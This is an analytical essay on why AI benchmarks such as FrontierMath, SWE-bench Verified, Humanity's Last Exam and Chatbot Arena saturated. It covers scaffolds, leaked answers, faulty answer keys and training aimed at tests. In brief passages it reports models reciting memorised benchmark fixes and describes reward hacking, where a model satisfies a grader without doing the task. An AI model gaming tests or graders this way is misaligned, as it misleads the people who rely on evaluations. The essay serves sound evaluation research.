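o3-mini got 32% on FrontierMath when OpenAI ran it with Python, but only 11% when Epoch AI ran it at the same high reasoning setting. The two scores have standard errors of about 3.5 and 1.8 points, so the 21-point gap is more than five times the combined error, too large to be due to chance.

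Access to Python probably doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results, because Epoch AI's setup also lets models run Python. Epoch AI lists other possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold of its own or more computation per answer. OpenAI also tested o3-mini on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The choice of problems can explain at most part of the gap. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 correct answers. If all 180 were among Epoch AI's 290 and o3-mini had failed all of the other 110, it would still have scored 20% on the larger set, almost twice what Epoch AI measured.

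Computation per answer probably explains more. Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. So in early 2025, o3-mini would have had about 100,000 tokens for everything it read and wrote on a problem. Each run of a Python program could last at most 30 seconds, long enough to count small cases but too short for a long search.

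OpenAI's high-scoring run was much longer. Glazer obtained its reasoning traces and described them as extremely long. The model used the extra length to check its work, and was fairly good at catching errors and backtracking until it was confident in a solution. Glazer also noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He thought the higher scores could come from some mix of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting. He was fairly sure the public could not get that performance from the model.

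OpenAI's lower score for o3-mini was close to Epoch AI's 11%, which suggests that the model scored about 10% under ordinary conditions and that OpenAI's special conditions produced the rest of its higher score. The published figures don't show how much of that came from Python. OpenAI later shared 29 of the model's raw traces, and Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* reports fourteen mathematicians' analysis of them. A trace of one attempt can show how a model reached an answer, but not whether a scaffold ran other attempts and chose between them.

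A later result on Tier 4 raises the same difficulty. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, a record for the tier when the paper came out in May. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. But the system used its own tools, with no limit on tokens or model calls. Under Epoch AI's standard conditions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 19%. The Google system may have used a newer model, so the scaffold may not account for the whole 29-point difference.

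### Scaffolds around the same model on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified allows cleaner comparisons because researchers have run the same models on it with different scaffolds. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) collects several of these comparisons. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%, and 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek reported that a later version of its R1 model scored 57.6% with Agentless, while the same version scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools.

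Small conveniences in a scaffold can make a large difference. SWE-agent shows a file 100 lines at a time, provides a search command, and has an editor that checks the code for errors. Other scaffolds produce several patches and choose the best, which costs more. Brand and Denain also found that some models often did not call the tools they had, and so failed the task regardless of their programming knowledge. Developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, so scores from one scaffold don't transfer easily to another. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also found in 2026, on a different coding benchmark, that GPT-5.4 did better in OpenAI's own coding program, Codex CLI, than in a scaffold that offered only a command line.

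Brand and Denain conclude that a score on SWE-bench Verified reflects the scaffold as much as the model. That is reasonable for two models released around the same time, but much less convincing as an explanation of the rise in scores since 2023. The SWE-bench team runs a "Bash Only" leaderboard, on which every model works in the same simple loop with a command line and no special tools. GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, scored 59.9% there. GPT-4o, an older and larger model, reached 33.2% with a much more elaborate scaffold, the better of the two it was tested with.

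The leaderboard is also a useful check on companies' claims. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed a new run of current models because the companies had not reported the results themselves.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI upgraded its tools, computing environment and token limits on 12 February 2026, then reran key models. Their scores improved "significantly", and the main chart now leaves out all earlier results. Epoch AI doesn't give the size of the gain, and because it changed everything at once, the scaffold's share is unknown. But the models had not changed, so the older scores had understated what they could do.

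The new version provides a command line and two editing tools in the formats that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Models get up to 2 million tokens of fresh text and 20 million of text they have already processed, and they almost never run out unless they get stuck in a loop. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history so that models can't look up the human programmer's fix.

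By then, the choice of scaffold affected scores as much as six months of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained almost eight points from a better scaffold alone.

These comparisons leave out the largest change, from no scaffold to a simple one. SWE-agent already let a model search and edit files, and the models tested in 2023 could do neither. The tasks suggest that this first step mattered a great deal. Experienced engineers could fix about 90% of the Verified tasks within an hour, and the 39% they could fix in under 15 minutes needed only five changed lines on average. Fixes of this size mostly require finding the right place and checking that the change works. Better file search alone would not have been enough, since GPT-4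 failed nearly all the original tasks even when given the right lines. It couldn't run the code, and it was a weaker programmer than later models. The launch experiments don't show how much each of these contributed.

### The search audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Some searchable questions got into HLE despite the rule against them. After publication, Phan and colleagues ran models with and without web search and flagged every question that a model answered correctly only with search. A model can also get a question right on a second try by luck, so people checked each flagged question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online.

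Phan and colleagues had cut the exam from 2,700 public questions to 2,500 by the time they finished it in April 2025. The cuts also included questions with errors, which members of the public had reported for a reward. They replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve, so they must have removed more than 200.

The team noted that models scored about the same after the audit as before. This is weak evidence of how searchable the exam had been, because those models worked without search and had mostly failed the removed questions. If a model scored 8.0% on 2,700 questions and the team then dropped 200 it had failed, its score would rise to 8.6%, well within the margin of error. Comparing the scores of models with search before and after the audit would have been more useful.

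The audit also had the same weakness as filtering against models. Phan and colleagues used the search assistants of early 2025, which were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with search and Perplexity's Sonar models. These could find facts that took one or two queries. A question that required twenty searches and a comparison of several specialist papers would probably have passed as non-searchable, but a later model trained to keep searching could still answer it.

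Even after the audit, web search and Python raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the exam by 13.4 points. That is about 335 more correct answers on 2,500 questions, well above the 200-odd questions that the team is known to have removed. Python must have supplied some of these answers, since 41% of the questions are in mathematics, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the team's paper. Others may have come from web pages that reproduce the exam's answers.

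Scores with search were much higher by the summer of 2026. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, ran the 2,158 text-only questions with live search and varied the number of search rounds. Its best result in August was 77.4%, for Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 56.8% without tools in April, but search can't be credited with the whole 20-point difference, because the models are different and OpenRouter left out the questions with images. At the exam's usual pace of 2.2 logits a year, four months of progress would have raised the score from 56.8% to about 73% without any search.

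### Which forecasts left tools out

The table converts each comparison into logits and then into months of progress, using the pace calculated earlier for each benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Weaker setup | Stronger setup | Gain in logits | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 33.2% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% | 0.4 | 2 |
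| DeepSeek-R1 (updated), SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 57.6% | 1.0 | 5 |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 11% | 32% | 1.3 | At most 5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, HLE | 36.6% | 50.0% | 0.5 | 3 |

A better setup was worth between two and five months of progress in every case. These figures are rough, and the pace of progress on each benchmark already includes some gains from better scaffolds. But testing the same model in the best available setup would have made a maker's expected saturation date only months earlier, while the makers who were wrong about FrontierMath were off by years.

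The SWE-bench forecast is the one most likely to have left tools out. Jimenez and colleagues implied that success was a long way off after testing models that could not run code, and scores were bound to rise once models could run it. Even so, the largest scaffold gain in the table is only about a fifth of the 5.4 logits that the best score gained by November 2025. The gain from adding a simple scaffold where there was none is unmeasured and could add a good deal to that. Better models, including ones trained to use tools, probably account for most of the rest.

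Phan and colleagues didn't mention tools in their forecast for HLE, but their launch scores and their rule against searchable questions suggest they had a model without tools in mind. Models without tools fell short of the forecast, so that assumption can't have made them underestimate progress.

GPQA accounted for web search from the start, but only by people. Scores jumped with o1 and o3 in 2024, before OpenAI released reasoning models that could search within ChatGPT, so tools are unlikely to explain those gains.

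FrontierMath let models run Python from the beginning. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls a feeling at the time that the benchmark "would be safe for years" and that models wouldn't exceed 5%. People who felt this missed how much more a better model would do with the same tool and a larger budget. Epoch AI made a similar misjudgement about Tier 4, where Python was also available. Its description of the tier, quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, allowed for some problems "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". AI systems had solved every problem in the corrected set 14 months after the tier's release.

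## Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

A model's score can also rise without any gain in ability when a benchmark's questions or answers reach the model through its training data or through a search during the test. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Wrong answer keys lower the score of a model that solved the questions. A benchmark can have both problems, and their effects can partly offset each other, which makes each one harder to notice.

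### How answers reach a model

Developers train language models on text from the web, where makers of public benchmarks post their questions. Anyone can download the 2,500 public questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with their answers. People copy such questions into code repositories, papers and discussion threads, and a model trained many times on the same question and answer can learn the answer. OpenAI advises benchmark makers to put a password on their files. It also advises developers to discard any document that contains a canary string, a unique marker that identifies a benchmark, but this doesn't catch copies without the marker.

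The answers to SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed. Programmers had already fixed the bugs behind its tasks, so the corrected code, the discussion of it and the release notes were online. A model trained on public code may learn the fixed version of a file without seeing SWE-bench. Removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data doesn't prevent this, because the projects that contain the fixes remain.

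A model with web access can also find answers during the test, and it isn't always clear what should count as a leak. Epoch AI lets models search the web on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The model broke no rule, but its solution is weaker evidence of its mathematical ability than the author intended.

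### Two tests for a leak

The usual test compares a model's score on the public questions with its score on a held-out set, which the makers keep private. Suppose a model would score *s* without any leak and can recite the answers to a share *f* of the public questions. Reciting helps only on questions it would otherwise miss, so its public score is

*s* + *f*(1 − *s*),

and the gap between its public and held-out scores is *f*(1 − *s*). A model that would score 40% honestly and can recite a tenth of the answers gets 46% on the public questions and 40% on the private ones.

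Researchers would need enough questions to notice those six points. With 2,500 public and 500 private questions, chance rarely produces a gap of more than about five points, so six would stand out. With 50 of each, chance can easily produce a gap of 15 points, and the leak would go unnoticed. The test also assumes that both sets are equally hard, which is only safe if the makers split the questions at random.

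If there is no held-out set, researchers can compare old questions with newly written ones. School mathematics contests are useful for this because their organisers write new problems every year. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* combined results from the 2025 AIME, the 2025 HMMT (a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT) and mock AIME papers from 2024 and 2025. A year earlier, models could solve only the easiest of these problems, but by the summer of 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had reached 85% and Grok 4 had reached 88%.

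Copies of old contests in the training data can't explain a model's scores on problems written after its training ended. But the 2025 contests took place early in the year, so a developer could have trained on them before releasing a model in the summer. The new questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which researchers can check by running an older model whose training ended before either set appeared.

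### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to clean up SWE-bench in 2024, when it had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and made 500 of them into SWE-bench Verified. After progress on that set slowed to six points in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks, and it published its findings on 23 February 2026.

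The audit covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) were extremely difficult or impossible to pass because of serious faults in the tests or the description.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests were too broad and checked for work the description didn't ask for. One description mentions only one missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests also check two other fixes that the original programmer made at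 the same time. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

The engineers audited the tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. o3 solved those repeatedly, which shows that their tests accept at least one solution. The whole set has at least 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4%. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Three reviewers had checked each task in 2024 and missed these faults.

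GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, a popular framework for building websites, had added the parameter around version 4.1. This information apparently came from Django's release notes, and it allowed the model to pass a test that it could not have passed from the task alone.

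OpenAI then looked for the same thing in other models, including other companies'. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and official fix for each task, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the cases that OpenAI published.

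All three models reproduced details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after a short hint from the description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the method for another, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the new code and the line numbers where it belonged when given only a task's ID.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many. A model that can recite a fix after 15 turns of prompting may not use it when it works on the task normally. OpenAI says it found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, mainly because they knew details that the descriptions left out, and the "edit_only" case fits that. OpenAI had a commercial interest in abandoning the benchmark, because Anthropic held the record on it, but it had first found the contamination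 in its own models.

The company now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of coding tasks. The same probing found contamination there, but in far fewer cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for and owns the 300 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose who was paying, which it requested before the launch in November 2024 and received before the o3 announcement in December. Many contributors hadn't known that OpenAI was paying. According to a LessWrong post cited by the news site The Decoder, most had believed that only Epoch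 AI would use their work.

Epoch AI published this account after the o3 announcement, while it was still finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. So o3's 25.2%, the score that shocked the makers, came before the model could be tested on held-out problems.

OpenAI now has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. On Tier 4 it has 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both the problems and the solutions for the other 20. The table shows how OpenAI's models did on each part. GPT-5 Pro's figures count problems it solved in at least one of two runs.

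| Model | Tier | Solutions OpenAI has | Held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If leaked solutions had produced GPT-5 Pro's successes, most of the eight problems it solved should have been among the 28 that OpenAI could see. Instead, five were among the 20 held-out problems. But eight is a small sample. The held-out problems make up 42% of the set, so a model with no leaked answers would on average have three or four of its eight solutions among them, and would have five or more about 18% of the time. A model that had seen one or two of the solutions could easily have produced the same result.

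GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see, so at most three of its eight solutions could have come from a leak. A model that had memorized all the solutions would have solved all 28.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly reports "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, but the model did better on the held-out problems than on the others by a suspiciously large margin. If the two sets were equally hard and nothing had leaked, a gap as big as GPT-5.2 Pro's would turn up only about 3% of the time, and one as big as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7% of the time. These results aren't independent, because the later models solved most of the problems that earlier ones had. Most likely, the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier for models. In that case, the comparison could miss a modest leak, since a few recited solutions would only narrow the gap.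 Testing models from Google or Anthropic on the same split would show whether the held-out problems are easier, because those companies never had access to the problems.

On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, which is the direction a leak would produce. With only 53 held-out solutions, the standard error of the gap is about 7.5 points, so Epoch AI rightly calls it statistically insignificant. If a leak caused the whole gap, the model could recite about 17% of the solutions OpenAI has, and its overall score should have been 42% instead of 50%. The test is also weaker on these tiers than on Tier 4, because OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems and could have worked out the answers itself.

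The scores of companies without access to the answers seem more persuasive than any of these splits. In Epoch AI's own tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3, close to the 40.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 at about the same time. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the benchmark. If that access had given OpenAI a large advantage, its competitors would not have caught up so easily.

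### Two exams with public questions

GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, and companies usually report their own scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI compared reported scores with its own runs on GPQA Diamond for eight models, each from a different developer. Seven of the reported scores came from the developers, and the eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The largest differences were for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta scored 2.8 points higher than Epoch AI did, and Mistral Large, whose reported score was 2.7 points lower. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. On average, the reported scores were about 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about one point.

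So the companies were not exaggerating their scores much through practices such as taking a majority vote over many attempts without saying so. But the comparison can't detect contamination, because a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well whether its developer or Epoch AI ran the test.

If o1 had improved on GPT-4o only by reciting leaked answers, it should have corrected about the same share of GPT-4o's mistakes in every subject. According to OpenAI's scores, it removed 82% of the errors in physics but only 41% in chemistry, a difference too large to be chance. Leaked answers could explain this only if they were much more common in physics, but longer calculation explains it without that assumption.

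HLE has private questions that could be used to check for leaks, but outsiders can't see the results. Phan and colleagues kept a private set from the start and built a second one from thousands of late submissions, which they describe as similar in difficulty and quality to the original questions. Scale AI, which runs the exam's leaderboard, says in its description of its method that it does not report any results on the private set. The public exam is large enough that comparing its scores with those on a private set of a few hundred questions could show whether models are answering a tenth of the public questions from memory.

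### Errors that hid progress

The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath had flagged about a third of the problems by May 2026. After human review, however, Epoch AI counted errors in 147 of the original 350, or 42%. Of these, 128 were in Tiers 1 to 3, where Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five.

Some errors were in a problem's wording, and others were in its answer or the grading program. Epoch AI found a mistake in the wording of one public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the answer key was for the intended version. Earlier, in January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem that had denied credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. On a set of 48 problems, one problem is worth about two percentage points.

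According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the ranking stayed about the same. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro held both records, at 50% and 38%. The increase came from both a better model and a more accurate answer key.

A rough calculation shows how far the errors could have lowered scores. Of the 300 original problems in the lower tiers, 172 needed no correction, so a model that solved only those would have scored 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. If none of its points came from faulty problems, it solved 87% of the sound ones. The real figure must be lower, because some errors were small and a model could still match the expected answer.

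The errors also made FrontierMath look further from saturation than it was. With a best score of 40% in December 2025, it appeared to have 60 points of room left, but it may have had fewer than 20.

HLE has the same problem, partly because Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After publication, they recruited students to solve a sample of the questions completely.

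FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, published the best-known outside audit of Humanity's Last Exam. It used experts and AI analysis to compare the chemistry and biology answers with the published literature, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues also reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

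They think the number of reviewers explains most of the difference. Their own figure rose from 18% to 25% when they counted a question as faulty if a single expert objected. Using several reviewers and considering a reply from the question's author lowered the figure, in some cases because one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some multiple-choice questions also ask for the most plausible option, and a reviewer looking for a perfect answer would reject them. A second audit of 300 questions gave a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the exam as a whole.

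Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. The team, from Alibaba and its Qwen model group, had outside experts judge each question, answer and worked solution, and ran several leading models eight times on each question to see whether they agreed with the answer key. It accepted 668 questions unchanged. It corrected 1,143, with two groups of experts independently proposing repairs and a third making the final choice. It left 689 as uncertain because it lacked the evidence or expertise to settle them.

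One corrected question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model draft text and the larger one accept or reject each word. The question was how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The answer key had "less than 100% of the time" because graphics chips can round the two calculations slightly differently. But the method assumes identical probabilities, so the correct answer is 100%.

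The 1,143 figure overstates the errors' effect on scores because it includes questions where only the worked solution was wrong, and graders ignore the worked solution. The models' results give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed and 10 points on the whole text-only exam, which implies that about 26% of the questions had changed in a way that could matter. Most other models' gains imply nearly the same share.

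| Model | Text-only exam, original | Text-only exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

On the changed questions, the models' scores under the old answer keys were between a sixth and two-fifths of their scores under the corrected keys. At a similar ratio, a perfect solver would score about 78% to 84% on the original exam, close to the roughly 85% implied by Phan and colleagues' disagreement rate. This estimate doesn't account for the 689 uncertain questions, which could lower the maximum score further.

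These corrections could favour AI systems. Zhai and colleagues used models both to find suspicious questions and to suggest repairs, so a mistake that several models share could have ended up in the new key. Experts made the final decisions, though. The models were much less often confidently wrong under the new key, but that would also happen if the key had moved towards the models' answers.

Wrong answer keys may also be the main reason Phan and colleagues' forecast missed. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 41.0%, nine points below the forecast. If it lost as many points to faulty questions as Gemini 3 Pro did, about eight, it would have scored about 49% on a corrected exam.

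### What faulty questions reveal about leaks

A wrong answer key can also help detect contamination. A model that works out the right answer is marked wrong, while a model that has memorised the key is marked right. Correcting the key raises the first model's score and lowers the second's.

Scores on HLE went up. GPT-5.2 matched the original key on only 14.4% of the changed questions, so it could have reproduced leaked answers to at most about that share of the exam. By the formula for contaminated scores, leaks could account for no more than 11 of its 33 points and 14 of Gemini 3 Pro's 40. The true figures are probably much lower, because some corrections clarified the wording without changing the answer. Leaked answers therefore can't explain most of the rise from 8%, at least for models working without web search.

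FrontierMath's correction also suggests that OpenAI's models were not reciting memorized solutions. OpenAI had the old solutions to most of the problems, including many wrong ones. If its models had been reciting them, they would have lost points on the corrected version, but Epoch AI reports that all the scores rose.

SWE-bench Verified gives the opposite result. If the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are among the 82 faulty ones, as seems likely, it passed 38% of the faulty tasks, which even a perfect programmer should have failed. It may have passed some of them by correctly guessing how a project names its functions. If it passed them all because the answers had leaked, and it knew the same share of the other answers, a score of 80% would correspond to about 68% without the leaks.

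So contamination could account for roughly 12 of the 78 points gained since 2023. It could account for all of the last six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, which came when models were running out of tasks that anyone could pass fairly. It explains the earlier gains much less well, because most of the fixes were already public when the 2023 models were trained, yet those models resolved only about 2% of the issues.

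GPQA has neither a held-out set nor a published count of recited answers, so the main evidence that leaked questions didn't have a large effect on its scores is that gains were uneven across subjects. ARC-AGI-2 is less exposed to leaks because ARC Prize checks scores on puzzles it doesn't publish.

Leaks could still matter most on HLE with web search. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 77.4% on the text-only questions with live search, about the lowest estimate of what a perfect solver would score against the original answer keys. Either models that can search have nearly saturated the exam, or some of them are finding its answers online. Anyone with a list of the questions whose answers were corrected could find out by running the same model on them and counting how often it gives the old, wrong answer.

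## Training aimed at well-known benchmarks

A developer can raise a model's score on a benchmark without seeing any of the questions, by training the model on similar tasks. Checks for leaked answers don't detect this practice, known as benchmark targeting. A held-out set contains the same kind of question as the public one, so a model trained on similar questions does about equally well on both.

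A company can raise its model's score on SWE-bench Verified in at least three ways. It can tune the model to the test's format, for instance by teaching it to use one scaffold's editing tools, which should help little elsewhere. It can train the model on thousands of other bug fixes from Python projects, which should help with any small Python bug but perhaps not with designing a new program. Or it can make the model a better programmer in general, which should raise its scores on every coding test and improve its real work. The score alone doesn't show which of these the company did. *AI in 2025*, an essay on the year's progress, calls the apparent gains "an unknown mixture" of real improvement, hidden contamination and training for the tests.

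A company that sells a coding assistant has good reason to train it on bug fixes, so training on tasks similar to a benchmark's isn't cheating. But such training can make a test saturate sooner than you would expect from progress elsewhere.

### From launch table to training target

Companies usually announce a new model with a table of its scores. Google's table for Gemini 3 covered nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Researchers can therefore guess well in advance which scores people will compare. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that people think "I want the evals to look great" at release and ask what reinforcement learning would help. He believed that they do this inadvertently, and that it could partly explain why models do better on tests than in practice.

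Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, was blunter in his year-end review, reproduced as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). Benchmarks have checkable answers, so developers can train on similar tasks. He wrote that teams inevitably build training tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks, and that "training on the test set is a new art form". Neither man gave figures, so their remarks are evidence that the practice exists but don't show how much it raises scores.

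SWE-bench was an obvious target. OpenAI quoted a score on SWE-bench Verified when it announced o3 in December 2024, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. John Yang, the co-creator of SWE-bench, told Snorkel AI that his team had accepted more than 300 entries on its public leaderboard. Yang also helped build SWE-smith, a tool that makes new tasks from a working Python project, for example by having a model rewrite part of the code so that its tests fail. Each task resembles one from SWE-bench, with broken code and tests that a fix must pass, and developers can make as many as they like.

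A developer could also prepare a model for most of SWE-bench Verified by training it on small bug fixes in a few well-known projects. Brand and Denain report that nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and more than 80% come from five. They also cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes.

### The market for training tasks

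Companies can also buy such tasks. A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated workplace where a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task has an instruction and a grader that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. Their examples include tasks much like those in SWE-bench Verified. The company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

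Most interviewees who gave a price said tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. At that price, 500 coding tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified, would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. Mechanize, a company in this business, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, which would add $1.2 million. The total is small for a company with billions in revenue. Sellers can also offer the same tasks to several companies, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so competitors may well be training on the same tasks.

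Buyers of training tasks want ones that the current model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath Tier 4 launched with model scores of 8.0% and 6.3%. Questions hard enough for a new benchmark are therefore often at about the right difficulty for training the next model. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the people best at creating training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks "that actually get used".

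Estimates of the total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026, which would still be less than $500 million. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train ChatGPT Agent. The Information, a technology news site, reports that the yearly revenue of one seller, Fleet, grew from $1 million to over $60 million within about a year. That figure comes from one unnamed person and is extrapolated from a single quarter.

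Most of this reported spending came in 2025 and 2026, but o3 had already scored 71.7% on SWE-bench by the end of 2024. Purchased environments can therefore account for only the last part of SWE-bench's rise, and for none of the gains on GPQA in 2024. Developers could have built their own tasks earlier, and o1's training in 2024 did include coding problems.

A grader that only runs tests rewards any code that passes them, including bad code. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a leading concern was "reward hacking", where a model satisfies the grader without doing the job. They also said buyers increasingly want tasks closer to how engineers work than the simple repair tasks that SWE-bench made familiar.

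### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The best-documented case of tuning to a test involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI system, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so it isn't a hard benchmark in the way GPQA is, but companies advertise their rank on it.

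In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how training on Arena conversations affects a model's performance on Arena questions. They trained three copies of a small language model identically, except that Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

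The win rate on the target more than doubled while the score on the unrelated exam stayed flat or dipped slightly, as one would expect if the model had only learned to please Arena users. Some of the gain may have come from leakage, because 7.3% of the Arena questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The experiment used a much smaller model than companies release, and the researchers made no effort to tune it, so the gain for a released model could be larger or smaller.

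Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in the Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If the versions are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation *σ*, the best score will exceed their true score by about 0.6*σ* on average for 2 versions, 2*σ* for 27 and 2.2*σ* for 50. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

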